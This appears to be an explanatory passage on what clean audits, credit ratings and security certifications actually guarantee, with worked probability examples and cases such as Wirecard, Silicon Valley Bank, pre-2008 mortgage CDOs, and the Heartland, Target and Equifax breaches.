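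If $5 million of the debts are fictitious, each draw has a 2.5 percent chance of landing on one. With 119 draws, the chance of missing them all is just under 5 percent. This is the rule of three again, and it accounts only for the risk of bad luck in sampling. The auditors must also recognise a fictitious debt when they draw one, and they may fail to if the "customer" who writes back is an accomplice.

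An audit ends with the auditors' opinion. In an *unqualified*, or clean, opinion, they state that the financial statements "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position under the accounting rules. If they disagree with part of the statements or couldn't check it, they can make an exception for that part. In worse cases, they state that the accounts as a whole are misleading, or decline to give an opinion.

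### The audit risk model

Auditors decide how much to test with a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*Inherent risk* is the chance that a material error arises. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's controls fail to stop or correct it. *Detection risk* is the miss rate, the chance that the auditors' tests then fail to find the error. *Audit risk* is the chance that all three happen and the auditors approve statements that are materially wrong.

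For the $200 million of customer debts, suppose the auditors put inherent risk at 80 percent and control risk at 50 percent, and will accept an audit risk of 5 percent. Detection risk can then be at most

0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5 percent

and 83 draws are enough. If they gave the company's controls no credit, control risk would be 100 percent, detection risk could be only 6.25 percent, and they would need 110 draws.

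In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies like this one, the figure for customer debts is materially wrong at 400 when the auditors arrive. The auditors find the error at 350 and miss it at 50. Companies usually correct the errors that their auditors find, so nearly all 1,000 receive a clean opinion, and about 5 percent of those opinions are wrong.

This result depends on the auditors having judged the controls correctly. Controls that work well against a careless clerk work badly against a chief executive who can order staff to ignore them. If the controls at these companies were useless, 800 companies would have a material error, and tests with a 12.5 percent miss rate would overlook 100 of them. Audit risk would be twice what the auditors had planned, and they might not be able to tell from their results. In practice, auditors usually grade inherent and control risk as high, moderate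 or low, because nobody can measure either for a particular company.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

A full audit gives *reasonable assurance*, which the profession's standards define as a high but not absolute level. A cheaper engagement called a review, which companies often use for quarterly figures, gives *limited assurance*. The accountants mostly question managers and look for figures that seem out of line, and they seldom contact customers or banks. Their conclusion is also worded more weakly. They report that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the statements are materially wrong. (Proposals for assurance levels for AI companies have since borrowed from this scheme.)

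Readers can usefully tell from the difference in wording that the accountants did less. But the standards don't give a percentage for either level, so readers still can't calculate how much a clean opinion should lower the odds of an error.

### What a clean opinion leaves out

Auditors must plan their work to have reasonable assurance of finding material misstatements, including those caused by fraud. A company can receive a clean opinion while an employee steals $300,000 through fake invoices, because that amount is far below the $5 million threshold. According to auditing standards, large frauds are harder to find than honest mistakes of the same size, because the people responsible forge documents and lie to the auditors.

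External auditors are seldom the first to find a fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) reports that 43 percent of the frauds came to light through a tip, 15 percent through the organisation's internal auditors and 2 percent through its external auditors. Yet 83 percent of the victims had external audits of their financial statements.

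The 2 percent figure doesn't measure the share of frauds an audit would catch, because it leaves out frauds that nobody has found, and a tip may expose a fraud before the auditors would have caught it. Most of the cases were also thefts smaller than audits are designed to detect. Only about 6 percent involved false financial statements, with a typical loss of $1 million, compared with $100,000 for theft and other misuse of assets. Audits may also deter fraud or shorten it. The typical loss was $100,000 at organisations with an external audit and $150,000 at those without, although audited organisations tend to have other safeguards too. The survey is good evidence against relying on an external audit to find ordinary theft, but it can't show how often auditors miss a large accounting fraud.

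A clean opinion doesn't mean that a company will survive, either. US auditors must consider whether there is substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for up to a year after the date of the statements, and must disclose any such doubt. But under the US auditing standard on this duty, readers should not treat the absence of a warning as assurance that the company will survive.

### The expectation gap

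Accountants call the distance between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver the *expectation gap*. Carl Liggio introduced the term in 1974 for the difference between the performance that accountants and the users of financial statements each have in mind. Brenda Porter's *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993) divided it into three parts:

- *Unreasonable expectations* are demands that auditors could not meet at a sensible cost, such as checking every transaction.
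- *Deficient standards* are duties that the public could reasonably expect of auditors but that laws and professional rules don't impose.
- *Deficient performance* is a failure to carry out existing duties properly.

Porter surveyed auditors and members of the public in New Zealand about the gap between what people expect of auditors and how they think auditors perform. She attributed about half of the gap to deficient auditing standards, about a third to unreasonable expectations and the rest to deficient performance by auditors. These shares are based on opinions, so they don't measure how often audits go wrong.

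Each part needs a different remedy. Explaining audits better to investors would help with the first part but would not stop an auditor from skipping a required check.

### Wirecard's bank balances

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the country's main share index in 2018. The accounting firm EY gave it clean opinions for about a decade. In June 2020, EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's total assets, that Wirecard claimed to hold in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines. The banks said Wirecard was not a client and the documents for the accounts were forged. Wirecard then admitted the money probably didn't exist, and filed for insolvency that month.

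A simple way for auditors to check a company's bank balance is to write to the bank and have it reply directly to them, so that the company can't alter the answer. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that EY had not done this between 2016 and 2018 for a bank in Singapore where Wirecard claimed to hold up to €1 billion. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

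EY called the case an elaborate fraud involving several parties, and argued that even a very thorough audit may fail to uncover a conspiracy. That is true of some conspiracies, but it is a weak defence here because the scheme fell apart once the banks themselves answered questions. In 2023 the German audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years.

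Investors could reasonably take a clean opinion to mean that the company's cash existed, and the existing standards already told auditors how to check. Most of the gap between what investors expected and what the audit delivered was therefore due to deficient performance. In the risk model's terms, EY might have planned for a low detection risk, but a test that accepts documents from the people under suspicion has almost no chance of catching a forgery. Checking more documents from the same people would not have helped.

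### Silicon Valley Bank's last audit

On 24 February 2023 the accounting firm KPMG gave a clean opinion on the parent company of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology firms. Regulators closed the bank 14 days later.

The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose, the bonds' market value fell. Accounting rules allow a bank to value bonds at roughly what it paid if it intends to keep them until they are repaid, and the bank did this for bonds it valued at $91 billion. It also disclosed their market value, $76 billion, in its financial statements. The $15 billion difference was almost as large as the shareholders' stake in the company, about $16 billion.

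The loss would not have mattered if the bank could have held the bonds to maturity. But more than 90 percent of its deposits were above the government insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March the bank announced a loss on other bonds it had sold, along with a plan to raise money. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion.

A depositor who took the clean opinion as a sign that the bank was safe expected something that KPMG hadn't promised. The opinion concerned whether the statements followed the accounting rules, and the alarming figure was in those statements. This case is therefore mainly about expectations, although two objections have some force. One is that KPMG already had a duty to consider whether the bank would survive the coming year, and knew about the bond losses and the uninsured deposits. KPMG's defenders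 can reply that a run of $42 billion in a day was hard to foresee in February. The other is that the rules are at fault, because a bank that may have to sell its bonds should have to value them at market prices. On this view, the case belongs under deficient standards.

Requiring auditors to give more warnings would create a particular risk for banks, because public doubt about whether a bank will survive can start a run that destroys it, even if the doubt was mistaken.

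### The regulator's inspections

An audit is an inspection that can itself be inspected. In the United States, this is the job of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress set up in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The PCAOB annually inspects audit firms with more than 100 publicly traded clients, and it inspects most others at least once every three years.

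Inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they look risky. Within each audit they pick certain areas, read the auditors' working papers and interview the team. If they suspect a problem, they discuss it with the firm and send written comments, which the firm may answer. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the published report. A *Part I.A deficiency* means the firm gave its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it.

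For the four largest firms, known as the Big Four, the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). It then dropped to 8 percent in 2025. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the figures for each firm, along with those for the next two largest:

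| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The inspections are limited too. In 2025 the PCAOB inspected only parts of 64 audits by each of the Big Four. At EY, for example, inspectors reviewed the work on inventory in 20 audits and found nothing wrong with it. In a description of its procedures, the PCAOB warns that an inspection report gives no assurance that a firm's audits are free of deficiencies that the report doesn't mention. The PCAOB also keeps criticisms of a firm's overall quality controls secret if the firm deals with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

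### Better audits or a laxer regulator

The published rate depends on how many of the selected audits are deficient and how many of those deficiencies inspectors find and the board publishes. Suppose that 25 percent of the selected audits were deficient in 2024 and that 80 percent of these ended up in a report, which gives the published 20 percent. The rate would fall to 8 percent the next year if only 10 percent of audits were deficient and the inspections stayed the same, or if 25 percent were still deficient but only 32 percent of those ended up in a report.

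George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, raised this problem in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True*, published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026. He argues that either the firms have improved greatly or the regulator has grown lax, and he suspects the second.

Kramer's first argument is the size of the drop. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate in 2025 would have been 14 or 17 percent, depending on the starting year. He calculates that chance alone would produce a fall from 20 to 8 percent about once in 14,000 times. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the inspectors may have changed how they selected audits, and Kramer suggests that Congress ask about this.

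He also points to political pressure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce staff. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to abolish the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision.

The dates on the reports made Kramer more suspicious. A year earlier, all four Big Four reports had the same date. This time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, and EY's rate had fallen furthest. Firms can dispute a draft report with the board, so one explanation is that some persuaded it to remove findings. Kramer admits that this adds one speculation to another, but he considers it even more speculative to credit the whole drop to huge improvements at four firms at once.

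Some evidence points the other way. *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) reported that the acting chair, George Botic, said in September 2025 that preliminary results for the six largest firms showed fewer flaws than in 2024. The new chair took office only in February 2026, so the new board can't be responsible for all of the improvement. But we can't tell from Botic's reported remarks how large the drop was before the board settled the final reports.

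The pattern across firms is also hard to explain as favours for the Big Four alone. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the rates for other groups. Among US firms that the PCAOB inspects every year but that are outside the global networks, the rate fell from 52 to 18 percent. These firms have much less political influence. The rate for foreign members of the global networks rose slightly, from 24 to 26 percent, which would be odd if the drop came from the regulator becoming lenient with everyone.

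EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB had credited the smaller improvement in 2024 partly to more in-person work, more training and closer supervision. These are plausible reasons for better audits, but nobody has shown that they account for a drop of this size.

The PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27 percent fewer than the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. This figure is also ambiguous, because either fewer offences or less interest in pursuing them could have caused the drop.

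Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps draft reports, the firms' replies and any appeals to the SEC confidential. Kramer notes that firms may still show these papers to their clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee each company's audit, and he thinks Congress could demand them too. He would have a strong case if the drafts contained many findings that the final reports lack. But even if they didn't, the inspectors might have looked less hard in the first place. A better test would have one group of experienced reviewers grade a mix of 2024 and 2025 files without knowing the year or the original result.

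When the PCAOB published its own review of the 2025 results in October 2026, its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said the board was still working to identify their causes. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reported that he also wants inspectors to use the firms' internal assessments more when looking for risky clients. This could direct inspectors to the right files sooner, but it would also make them depend on the judgement of the firms they inspect and make later rates harder to compare with earlier ones.

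### One restatement in 312 audits

The auditing profession argues that people worry too much about these rates, whether high or low. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, points out that a deficiency is a problem with the auditor's evidence and doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. According to its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a *restatement*, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.

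The six largest firms carried out the 312 audits, and about 39 of these had a Part I.A deficiency. At least 38 of the deficient audits therefore had not led to a restatement. This supports the profession's point that a deficient audit is poor evidence of false accounts, and inspectors' criticism of a company's auditor is not by itself a good reason for an investor to sell shares.

The small number of restatements doesn't show that the deficient audits would have caught materially wrong accounts. If 2 percent of these companies had such accounts, we would expect fewer than one among the 39 with deficient audits. Restatements would then be rare even if none of those audits could detect wrong accounts.

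A restatement also requires somebody to discover the error, and PCAOB inspectors are poorly placed to do so. They see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, but have no direct access to its managers or books. The PCAOB says it often can't tell whether the accounts behind a deficient audit are materially wrong. The count of restatements therefore omits an unknown share of errors, and it may not reflect a fraud for years. Investors who judged EY's work at Wirecard by the lack of restatements would have found no fault with it in 2018.

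The Center for Audit Quality adds that the inspected audits may not represent all of a firm's work, and that rates may not be comparable from one year to the next. This is a fair warning about the 26 percent rate, but it applies equally to the fall to 8 percent, which the Center presents in the same statement as a sign of "meaningful progress".

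## Credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

A credit rating is a forecast, whereas an audit checks figures for a year that has already ended. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay and publishes the estimate as a letter grade. AAA is the top grade, everything down to BBB− is *investment grade*, and anything lower is "junk". For an investor looking for safe bonds, AAA is the equivalent of a clean inspection result. The company issuing the bonds usually pays the agency to rate them, just as a company usually pays its own auditor.

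The three main rating agencies are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US investigation of the 2008 crisis.

### From mortgages to a letter grade

To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank put thousands of home loans into a pool and sold investors claims on the homeowners' payments. It divided these claims into layers called *tranches*. The senior tranche lost money only after losses had wiped out the junior tranches. In a $100 million pool with $20 million of junior tranches, senior investors lost nothing unless the pool lost more than $20 million.

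The bank gave the agency a file listing each loan's size, the borrower's credit score, the value of the house and similar details. Analysts ran this file through a model that estimated how many borrowers would default and how much the sale of their homes would recover. The model also estimated losses in harsher conditions, and a tranche had to withstand a certain level of stress to earn each grade. If an AAA tranche had to survive a 20 percent loss, the bank could sell $80 million of a $100 million pool as AAA. Banks knew roughly what the models required, so they could adjust a pool until it just passed. A committee at the agency then voted on the grade.

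### The two-loan example

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the weak point of this method with a pool of two loans. Each loan has a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The junior tranche pays $1 only if both borrowers repay, and the senior tranche pays $1 unless both default.

If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If the two borrowers always default together, it fails 10 percent of the time. An agency could judge each loan's risk correctly and still understate the senior tranche's risk tenfold. The grade depended on the correlation between defaults, which doesn't appear in a file of loan data.

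Past defaults may not reveal it either. Suppose house prices rise in nine years out of ten, and each loan then has a 5 percent chance of default. In the tenth year prices fall and the chance is 55 percent. Each loan still defaults 10 percent of the time on average, but the chance that both default is

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

An analyst whose data came only from years of rising prices would see loans default independently at a rate of 5 percent and estimate the senior tranche's risk at 0.25 percent, a thirteenth of the true figure. More data from similar years would make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. Falling house prices affect every loan at once, much as a shared blind spot affects every auditor on a team.

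### Repackaging the risky tranches

AAA tranches sold easily, but BBB tranches were harder to sell. Banks therefore bought BBB tranches from many pools, combined them into a new pool and cut that into tranches too. The result was a *collateralized debt obligation*, or CDO. The rating agencies typically rated about 80 percent of a CDO AAA. As the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* explains, the agencies believed that if one BBB security went bad, another was unlikely to go bad at the same time.

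In the two-loan example, the junior tranche fails 19 percent of the time if defaults are independent. A new senior tranche can be built from this junior tranche and the junior tranche of another pair of loans. It fails only if both junior tranches fail, which happens 3.6 percent of the time under the same assumption. The new tranche therefore appears safer than any of the four loans, even though it is built from the riskiest claims on them. But if the four borrowers always default together, its risk is 10 percent.

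Coval and colleagues also simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, and the correlation between defaults in the same pool was 20 percent. They cut each pool into three tranches and built a CDO from the 40 middle ones. Then they changed one input at a time to see what grade each tranche deserved (the table leaves out pluses and minuses):

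| Changed input | Senior tranche of a first pool | Middle tranche of the CDO | Senior tranche of the CDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Default risk 7.5% | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Default risk 10% | A | Below the scale | AAA |
| Default risk 12.5% | BBB | Below the scale | B |
| Correlation 40% | A | B | AAA |
| Correlation 60% | BBB | C | AAA |

If the default risk is 7.5 percent instead of 5, the bonds stay in the BB range, but the middle tranche of the CDO drops from AAA to the bottom of investment grade. If the risk is 10 percent, that tranche loses half of its expected payoff. The first-round senior tranche also loses its AAA grade at 10 percent, but its expected payoff falls by only 0.01 percent.

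The inputs are illustrative and don't describe a particular market. Real CDOs may have been more fragile than the simulated ones, because the simulation assumes that defaults in different pools are independent.

### What happened to the AAA securities

The rating agencies' record looked excellent until the crisis, but it came largely from years when house prices were rising. By mid-September 2007, only 0.04 percent of the mortgage securities that S&P had originally rated AAA had defaulted, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Downgrades had already begun by then. In July 2007, Moody's and S&P cut the ratings of hundreds of subprime securities (those backed by loans to borrowers with weak credit) within a few days. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put under review more than 6,300 mortgage securities and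 1,900 CDOs.

By February 2010, 93 percent of the subprime securities issued in 2006 with an AAA rating had been downgraded to junk, as had 91 percent of those issued in 2007. CDOs did worse because many defaulted outright. S&P had put the chance that an AAA-rated CDO would default within five years at about 0.12 percent, but by its own later count about 28 percent did.

A downgrade does not necessarily mean that investors lose money. By 2013, first-round AAA mortgage securities had lost only about 2.3 percent of their original value on average, so investors who were able to hold them recovered most of their money. The BBB tranches that went into CDOs did far worse. Coval and colleagues cite an index of 20 such tranches from early 2007, which fell from about 98 cents on the dollar to 5 cents by August 2008.

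### Wrong models and unchecked loans

Direct evidence shows that the models were wrong. On a conference call in March 2007, Fitch's staff told the investment firm First Pacific Advisors that Fitch's model depended on borrowers' credit scores and on house prices continuing to rise by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat, and would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent a year for a long time. Moody's later admitted that it had given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities because of a programming error.

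The data that went into the models were also unreliable. The agencies generally didn't check the banks' figures against the loan files. Clayton Holdings, a company that banks hired to review samples of the loans they were buying, found in 2006 and early 2007 that 28 percent of the loans it reviewed failed to meet the lenders' own standards. The banks accepted 39 percent of those anyway. When Fitch examined 45 loan files in late 2007, it found signs of fraud or misstatement in almost every one. Fitch had chosen loans that went bad early, so this doesn't show how common fraud was in general.

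Bad data probably made the crisis worse, but checking every file would not have fixed the models, because borrowers with accurate files may also default when house prices fall and they cannot refinance. However, lax lending raised the average default rate, and because the same lenders supplied many pools, it also raised the correlation between defaults in different pools.

### Payment by issuers and rating shopping

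The bank that issued a security also paid for its rating, and could take its business to another agency. Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from rating such securities in 2006, more than from rating ordinary corporate bonds. In an internal message that US regulators found, an analyst worried that her agency's model missed half of a deal's risk and wrote that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

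*Rating shopping* can inflate grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies mistakenly gives a risky tranche AAA 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. A bank that asks all three and uses only the best rating gets an undeserved AAA 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³). If investors insist on AAA from two agencies, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) examined downgrades for signs that issuers had shopped for lenient ratings. Tranches with only one rating did worse than those with more, which is consistent with shopping. But more than 80 percent of tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping for a single lenient agency can't explain most of the failures. A second rating gave little protection because the agencies' models shared the same basic design and all failed to account for how a weak economy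 would hit many borrowers at once.

Errors in the models therefore seem to be the main direct cause. Payment by issuers helps explain why the agencies were slow to correct them. An agency with a stricter model would have lost business to the other two, and the Senate subcommittee listed the drive for market share and pressure from banks among the causes. Issuer payment can't be the whole explanation, because companies also paid for the ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings proved much more reliable. One difference is that a bank could redesign a CDO until it got the rating it wanted under the model, whereas a manufacturer can't easily change its business to get a better rating.

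### The agencies' defence

The agencies argued that their ratings were opinions about the future, protected by American law much as newspaper editorials are, and that they never advised anyone to buy. They also said that ratings only rank securities from safer to riskier and don't promise a particular default rate. But they used the same letters for CDOs as for corporate bonds, so investors naturally assumed that AAA meant the same thing for both.

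Their other argument was that hardly anyone foresaw a national fall in house prices. This is largely true, and bank regulators and investors made the same mistake. But a rating depends on how likely a fall is, even if no one expects one. In Fitch's figures, AAA corporate bonds had a 0.19 percent chance of default over ten years. A tranche that would default if prices fell nationally could meet that standard only if the chance of such a fall over ten years was below about one in 500. By the rule of three, fifty years of rising prices are too few to justify that much confidence.

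Moody's pointed out that it had published warnings about the mortgage market since 2003. But Insurance Journal (2011) reported that documents from the Senate inquiry showed Moody's and S&P had failed to act on their own internal warnings. Investors and regulators who looked only at the rating would also have missed any warning in a research note.

### Rules that relied on ratings

Credit ratings were legally opinions, but the law required many institutions to use them. Federal rules limited some institutions to investment-grade securities. International banking rules let a bank hold half as much *capital* (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones.

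Rules that required certain ratings changed what buyers wanted from a rating. A buyer who relies on ratings to avoid losses wants them to be accurate, but a bank that needs AAA securities to meet a rule may prefer a generous agency, especially if the security pays a little more interest than other AAA bonds. The rating is useful to that bank even if nobody there believes it. The rules also made downgrades more damaging, because institutions that could hold only investment-grade securities had to sell any that lost that status, which pushed prices down further.

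### Reforms and private ratings

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. It also set up an office to examine the rating agencies every year, but left the practice of issuers paying for their ratings largely unchanged. The Senate subcommittee suggested that regulators rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, which would have given investors something close to a miss rate. S&P paid about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's $864 million in 2017 to settle government claims over their pre-crisis ratings.

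In the United States, however, states regulate insurance and still set insurers' capital requirements largely by ratings. According to the Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026), a life insurer needs about $1.5 million of capital for a $100 million bond rated BBB, less than half what it needs if the bond is rated BB. Insurers increasingly use *private letter ratings*, which the public can't see.

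In *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Drexler and Polacek (2026) found that life insurers' holdings with private ratings had grown about tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025. The insurers that stood to lose most from a change in capital rules proposed in 2017 increased their use of private ratings the most, which suggests that they wanted more than confidentiality. Judging by later defaults, private ratings were about one step too generous on average, and three steps too generous among investment-grade bonds.

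In this market the investor pays for the rating. That arrangement, which reformers have often proposed as a remedy for inflated ratings, doesn't help if a rule rewards the investor for getting a high rating.

Drexler and Polacek also warn against overstating the inflation. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than publicly rated ones, but much of the difference compensated buyers for holding bonds that are hard to sell, a risk that ratings don't claim to measure. A Columbia Business School study found that privately rated debt was about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss. In *Private Credit*, the rating agency KBRA disputes the study's interpretation of its evidence. Even by the study's estimate, reported by Institutional Investor, insurers would need at most $4.5 billion more capital a year for $481 billion of holdings, so the problem looks much smaller than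 the one in 2007. But that estimate comes from years without a severe recession, so it is weak evidence of how many of these borrowers would default together in one.

Since January 2026, state regulators and their national association, the NAIC, have been able to challenge a rating they consider unreasonable. They can compare it with other agencies' ratings of similar securities and with the interest the rated security pays. Rodriguez (2026) reported in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* that in September the NAIC was also planning further checks on ratings and valuations.

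## Security certificates and penetration tests before major breaches

Many businesses need a security certificate, much as banks needed AAA ratings. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard require companies that handle card payments to show each year that they meet a security standard, and corporate customers often won't buy software from a supplier that has no certificate or audit report. Some companies have passed these checks while thieves were inside their networks.

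### What the checks examine

The *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, or PCI DSS, has 12 main requirements on matters such as software updates and the storage of card numbers. Approved assessors examine large companies, and smaller ones may certify themselves. A council founded by five card networks maintains the standard, and the networks enforce it.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Auditors check that an organisation identifies its risks, chooses measures against them and reviews whether those measures work. A company could have one data centre certified and truthfully advertise an ISO 27001 certificate, even though the certificate did not cover its other sites.

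In a *SOC 2* report, an accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's controls, with the same "reasonable assurance" as a financial audit. Suppose a company has a rule to cancel the passwords of departing staff within a day. For a Type I report, the auditors check whether the rule is suitable and in place. For a Type II report, they also check when passwords stopped working for a sample of people who left.

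In a *penetration test*, hired specialists try to break into agreed systems.

| Check | Who sets the scope | Period the result describes | What a clean result may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS assessment | The standard covers systems that handle card data or connect to them; the company identifies these and the assessor reviews the list | The time of the assessment, repeated yearly | The assessor found the requirements met |
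| ISO 27001 certificate | The organisation | Three years, with a shorter audit each year | The organisation manages security as the standard requires, within the stated scope |
| SOC 2 Type I | The company | One date | The controls were suitably designed |
| SOC 2 Type II | The company | Usually 3 to 12 months in the past | The controls also worked during that period |
| Penetration test | The client, in agreement with the testers | The days of the test | These testers did not get into these targets in the time they had |

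Penetration testers resemble the covert testers at airports, but they have a fixed number of days, and real attackers can take longer. Suppose a skilled person needs 60 days on average to find a flaw, with the same chance of success each day. A ten-day test will find it about 15 percent of the time (1 − e^(−10/60)), so a clean result lowers the odds of such a flaw by only 15 percent. An attacker who spends 180 days will find it 95 percent of the time.

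### Heartland's certificate and the old web form

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for about 169,000 small and medium-sized American businesses. Its 2008 annual report (*Form 10-K*) states that an outside assessor had confirmed the company's compliance with PCI DSS every year since the standard began, most recently in April 2008.

By then, intruders had been in its corporate network for months. Cheney (2010), in *Heartland Payment Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia paper, traces the attack to a web form written about eight years earlier. In late 2007, attackers used a flaw in the form that let outsiders send commands to a database. They spent almost six months hiding and looking for a way into the separate network that processed payments. They then installed software on that network that copied card data as it passed through.

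Visa warned Heartland about suspicious activity in late October 2008, but Heartland didn't find the thieves' software until 13 January 2009. The thieves had obtained the details of 130 million accounts, according to Tushnet (2011). They copied card data in transit, which industry rules did not require Heartland to encrypt.

Several annual assessments had missed the flaw, as had Heartland's own audits and continuous monitoring. Its chief executive, Robert Carr, concluded that auditors need a wide enough scope, because the intruders reached the payment network through a different network. The intruders had probably not reached the payment network by the time of the April assessment, so if the assessors looked only there, they may have been right that it was free of intruders.

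A routine assessment could easily have missed the flaw even if the web form had been in scope. After the breach, Heartland had to hire a specialist investigator, who needed six weeks to find out how the thieves had got in, despite knowing that there had been a break-in.

The dates are even closer together at the supermarket chain Hannaford. *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2010), the record of a March 2009 hearing, reports that Hannaford learned on 27 February 2008 that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network, and received its PCI DSS certification the next day.

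### Target and Equifax

The retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013, according to its chief executive at the time. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) describes how thieves stole the personal and financial information of up to 110 million customers that November and December. These customers included the holders of about 40 million payment cards. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* put Target's reported costs at $248 million.

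The attackers entered Target's network through a small heating and air-conditioning contractor that had access to it, according to Bizety's summary of the Senate report. An assessment of Target's own machines could not have shown that this contractor was secure. Target's systems detected the attack, but IAPP's *Senate Report Says Target Missed Opportunities to Stop Breach* says the company allegedly failed to respond to their warnings. An assessor who checks only that an alarm is installed and switched on won't learn whether anyone will respond to it.

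In 2017, attackers stole the personal information of about 148 million people from Equifax, a US credit bureau that held an ISO 27001 certificate. The certificate may not have covered the system that the attackers entered, so this case is weaker evidence against certification than Heartland's. It is more useful for showing how quickly a clean result can go out of date.

The attackers used a flaw in widely used web software. The flaw became public on 7 March 2017, and the Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax the next day. According to SecurityWeek's report on an investigation by House committee staff, Equifax forwarded the alert to more than 400 people and held a meeting about it, but failed to update one internet-facing system. That system remained vulnerable for 145 days.

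A security scan on 6 March would probably not have found a flaw that nobody had announced, so even an excellent result would have been out of date within a day. An auditor who later asked for proof that Equifax handled such alerts could have seen the email and a record of the meeting, but only a check of the machines would have revealed the missing update.

A yearly check could have found Equifax's other failure, an expired digital certificate (a kind of electronic identity document). The equipment that inspected encrypted traffic needed a valid certificate, but its certificate had expired 19 months before Equifax discovered the breach, according to IT World Canada's *Congress report*. The attackers could therefore remove data without the company noticing.

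### Was any breached company compliant?

Robert Russo, who ran the council behind PCI DSS, told the House hearing that the council had "never found a breached entity to have been in full compliance". He explained that a company can fall out of compliance almost immediately after passing, for example by delaying a software update. Joseph Majka of Visa said that a few companies had suffered breaches after passing, and that in every case Visa's reviews had found gaps in the company's controls that contributed to the breach.

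The claim that a breached company was non-compliant is a real finding if investigators can name the requirement it broke and show, from evidence other than the breach, that it had broken it beforehand. If the breach itself counts as proof of non-compliance, the claim is circular, because no breached company could ever count as compliant, even if the standard were useless.

Visa said it found specific gaps, so its reply wasn't circular in this simple way. But investigators search harder after a breach than an assessor does in a normal year, and with enough searching they may find a gap almost anywhere. Suppose a standard has 200 detailed checks, and on a given day a typical company has a 99 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Only 13 percent of companies would then meet all 200. Even if compliance gave no protection, there would be a 24 percent chance that ten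 breached companies were all non-compliant. If companies had a 98 percent chance of meeting each check, that figure would rise to 84 percent.

Visa's requirement that a gap contributed to the breach helps, but investigators who already know how an attack ended may easily conclude that a gap contributed. To learn whether the gaps matter, they would have to examine certified companies without a breach just as closely.

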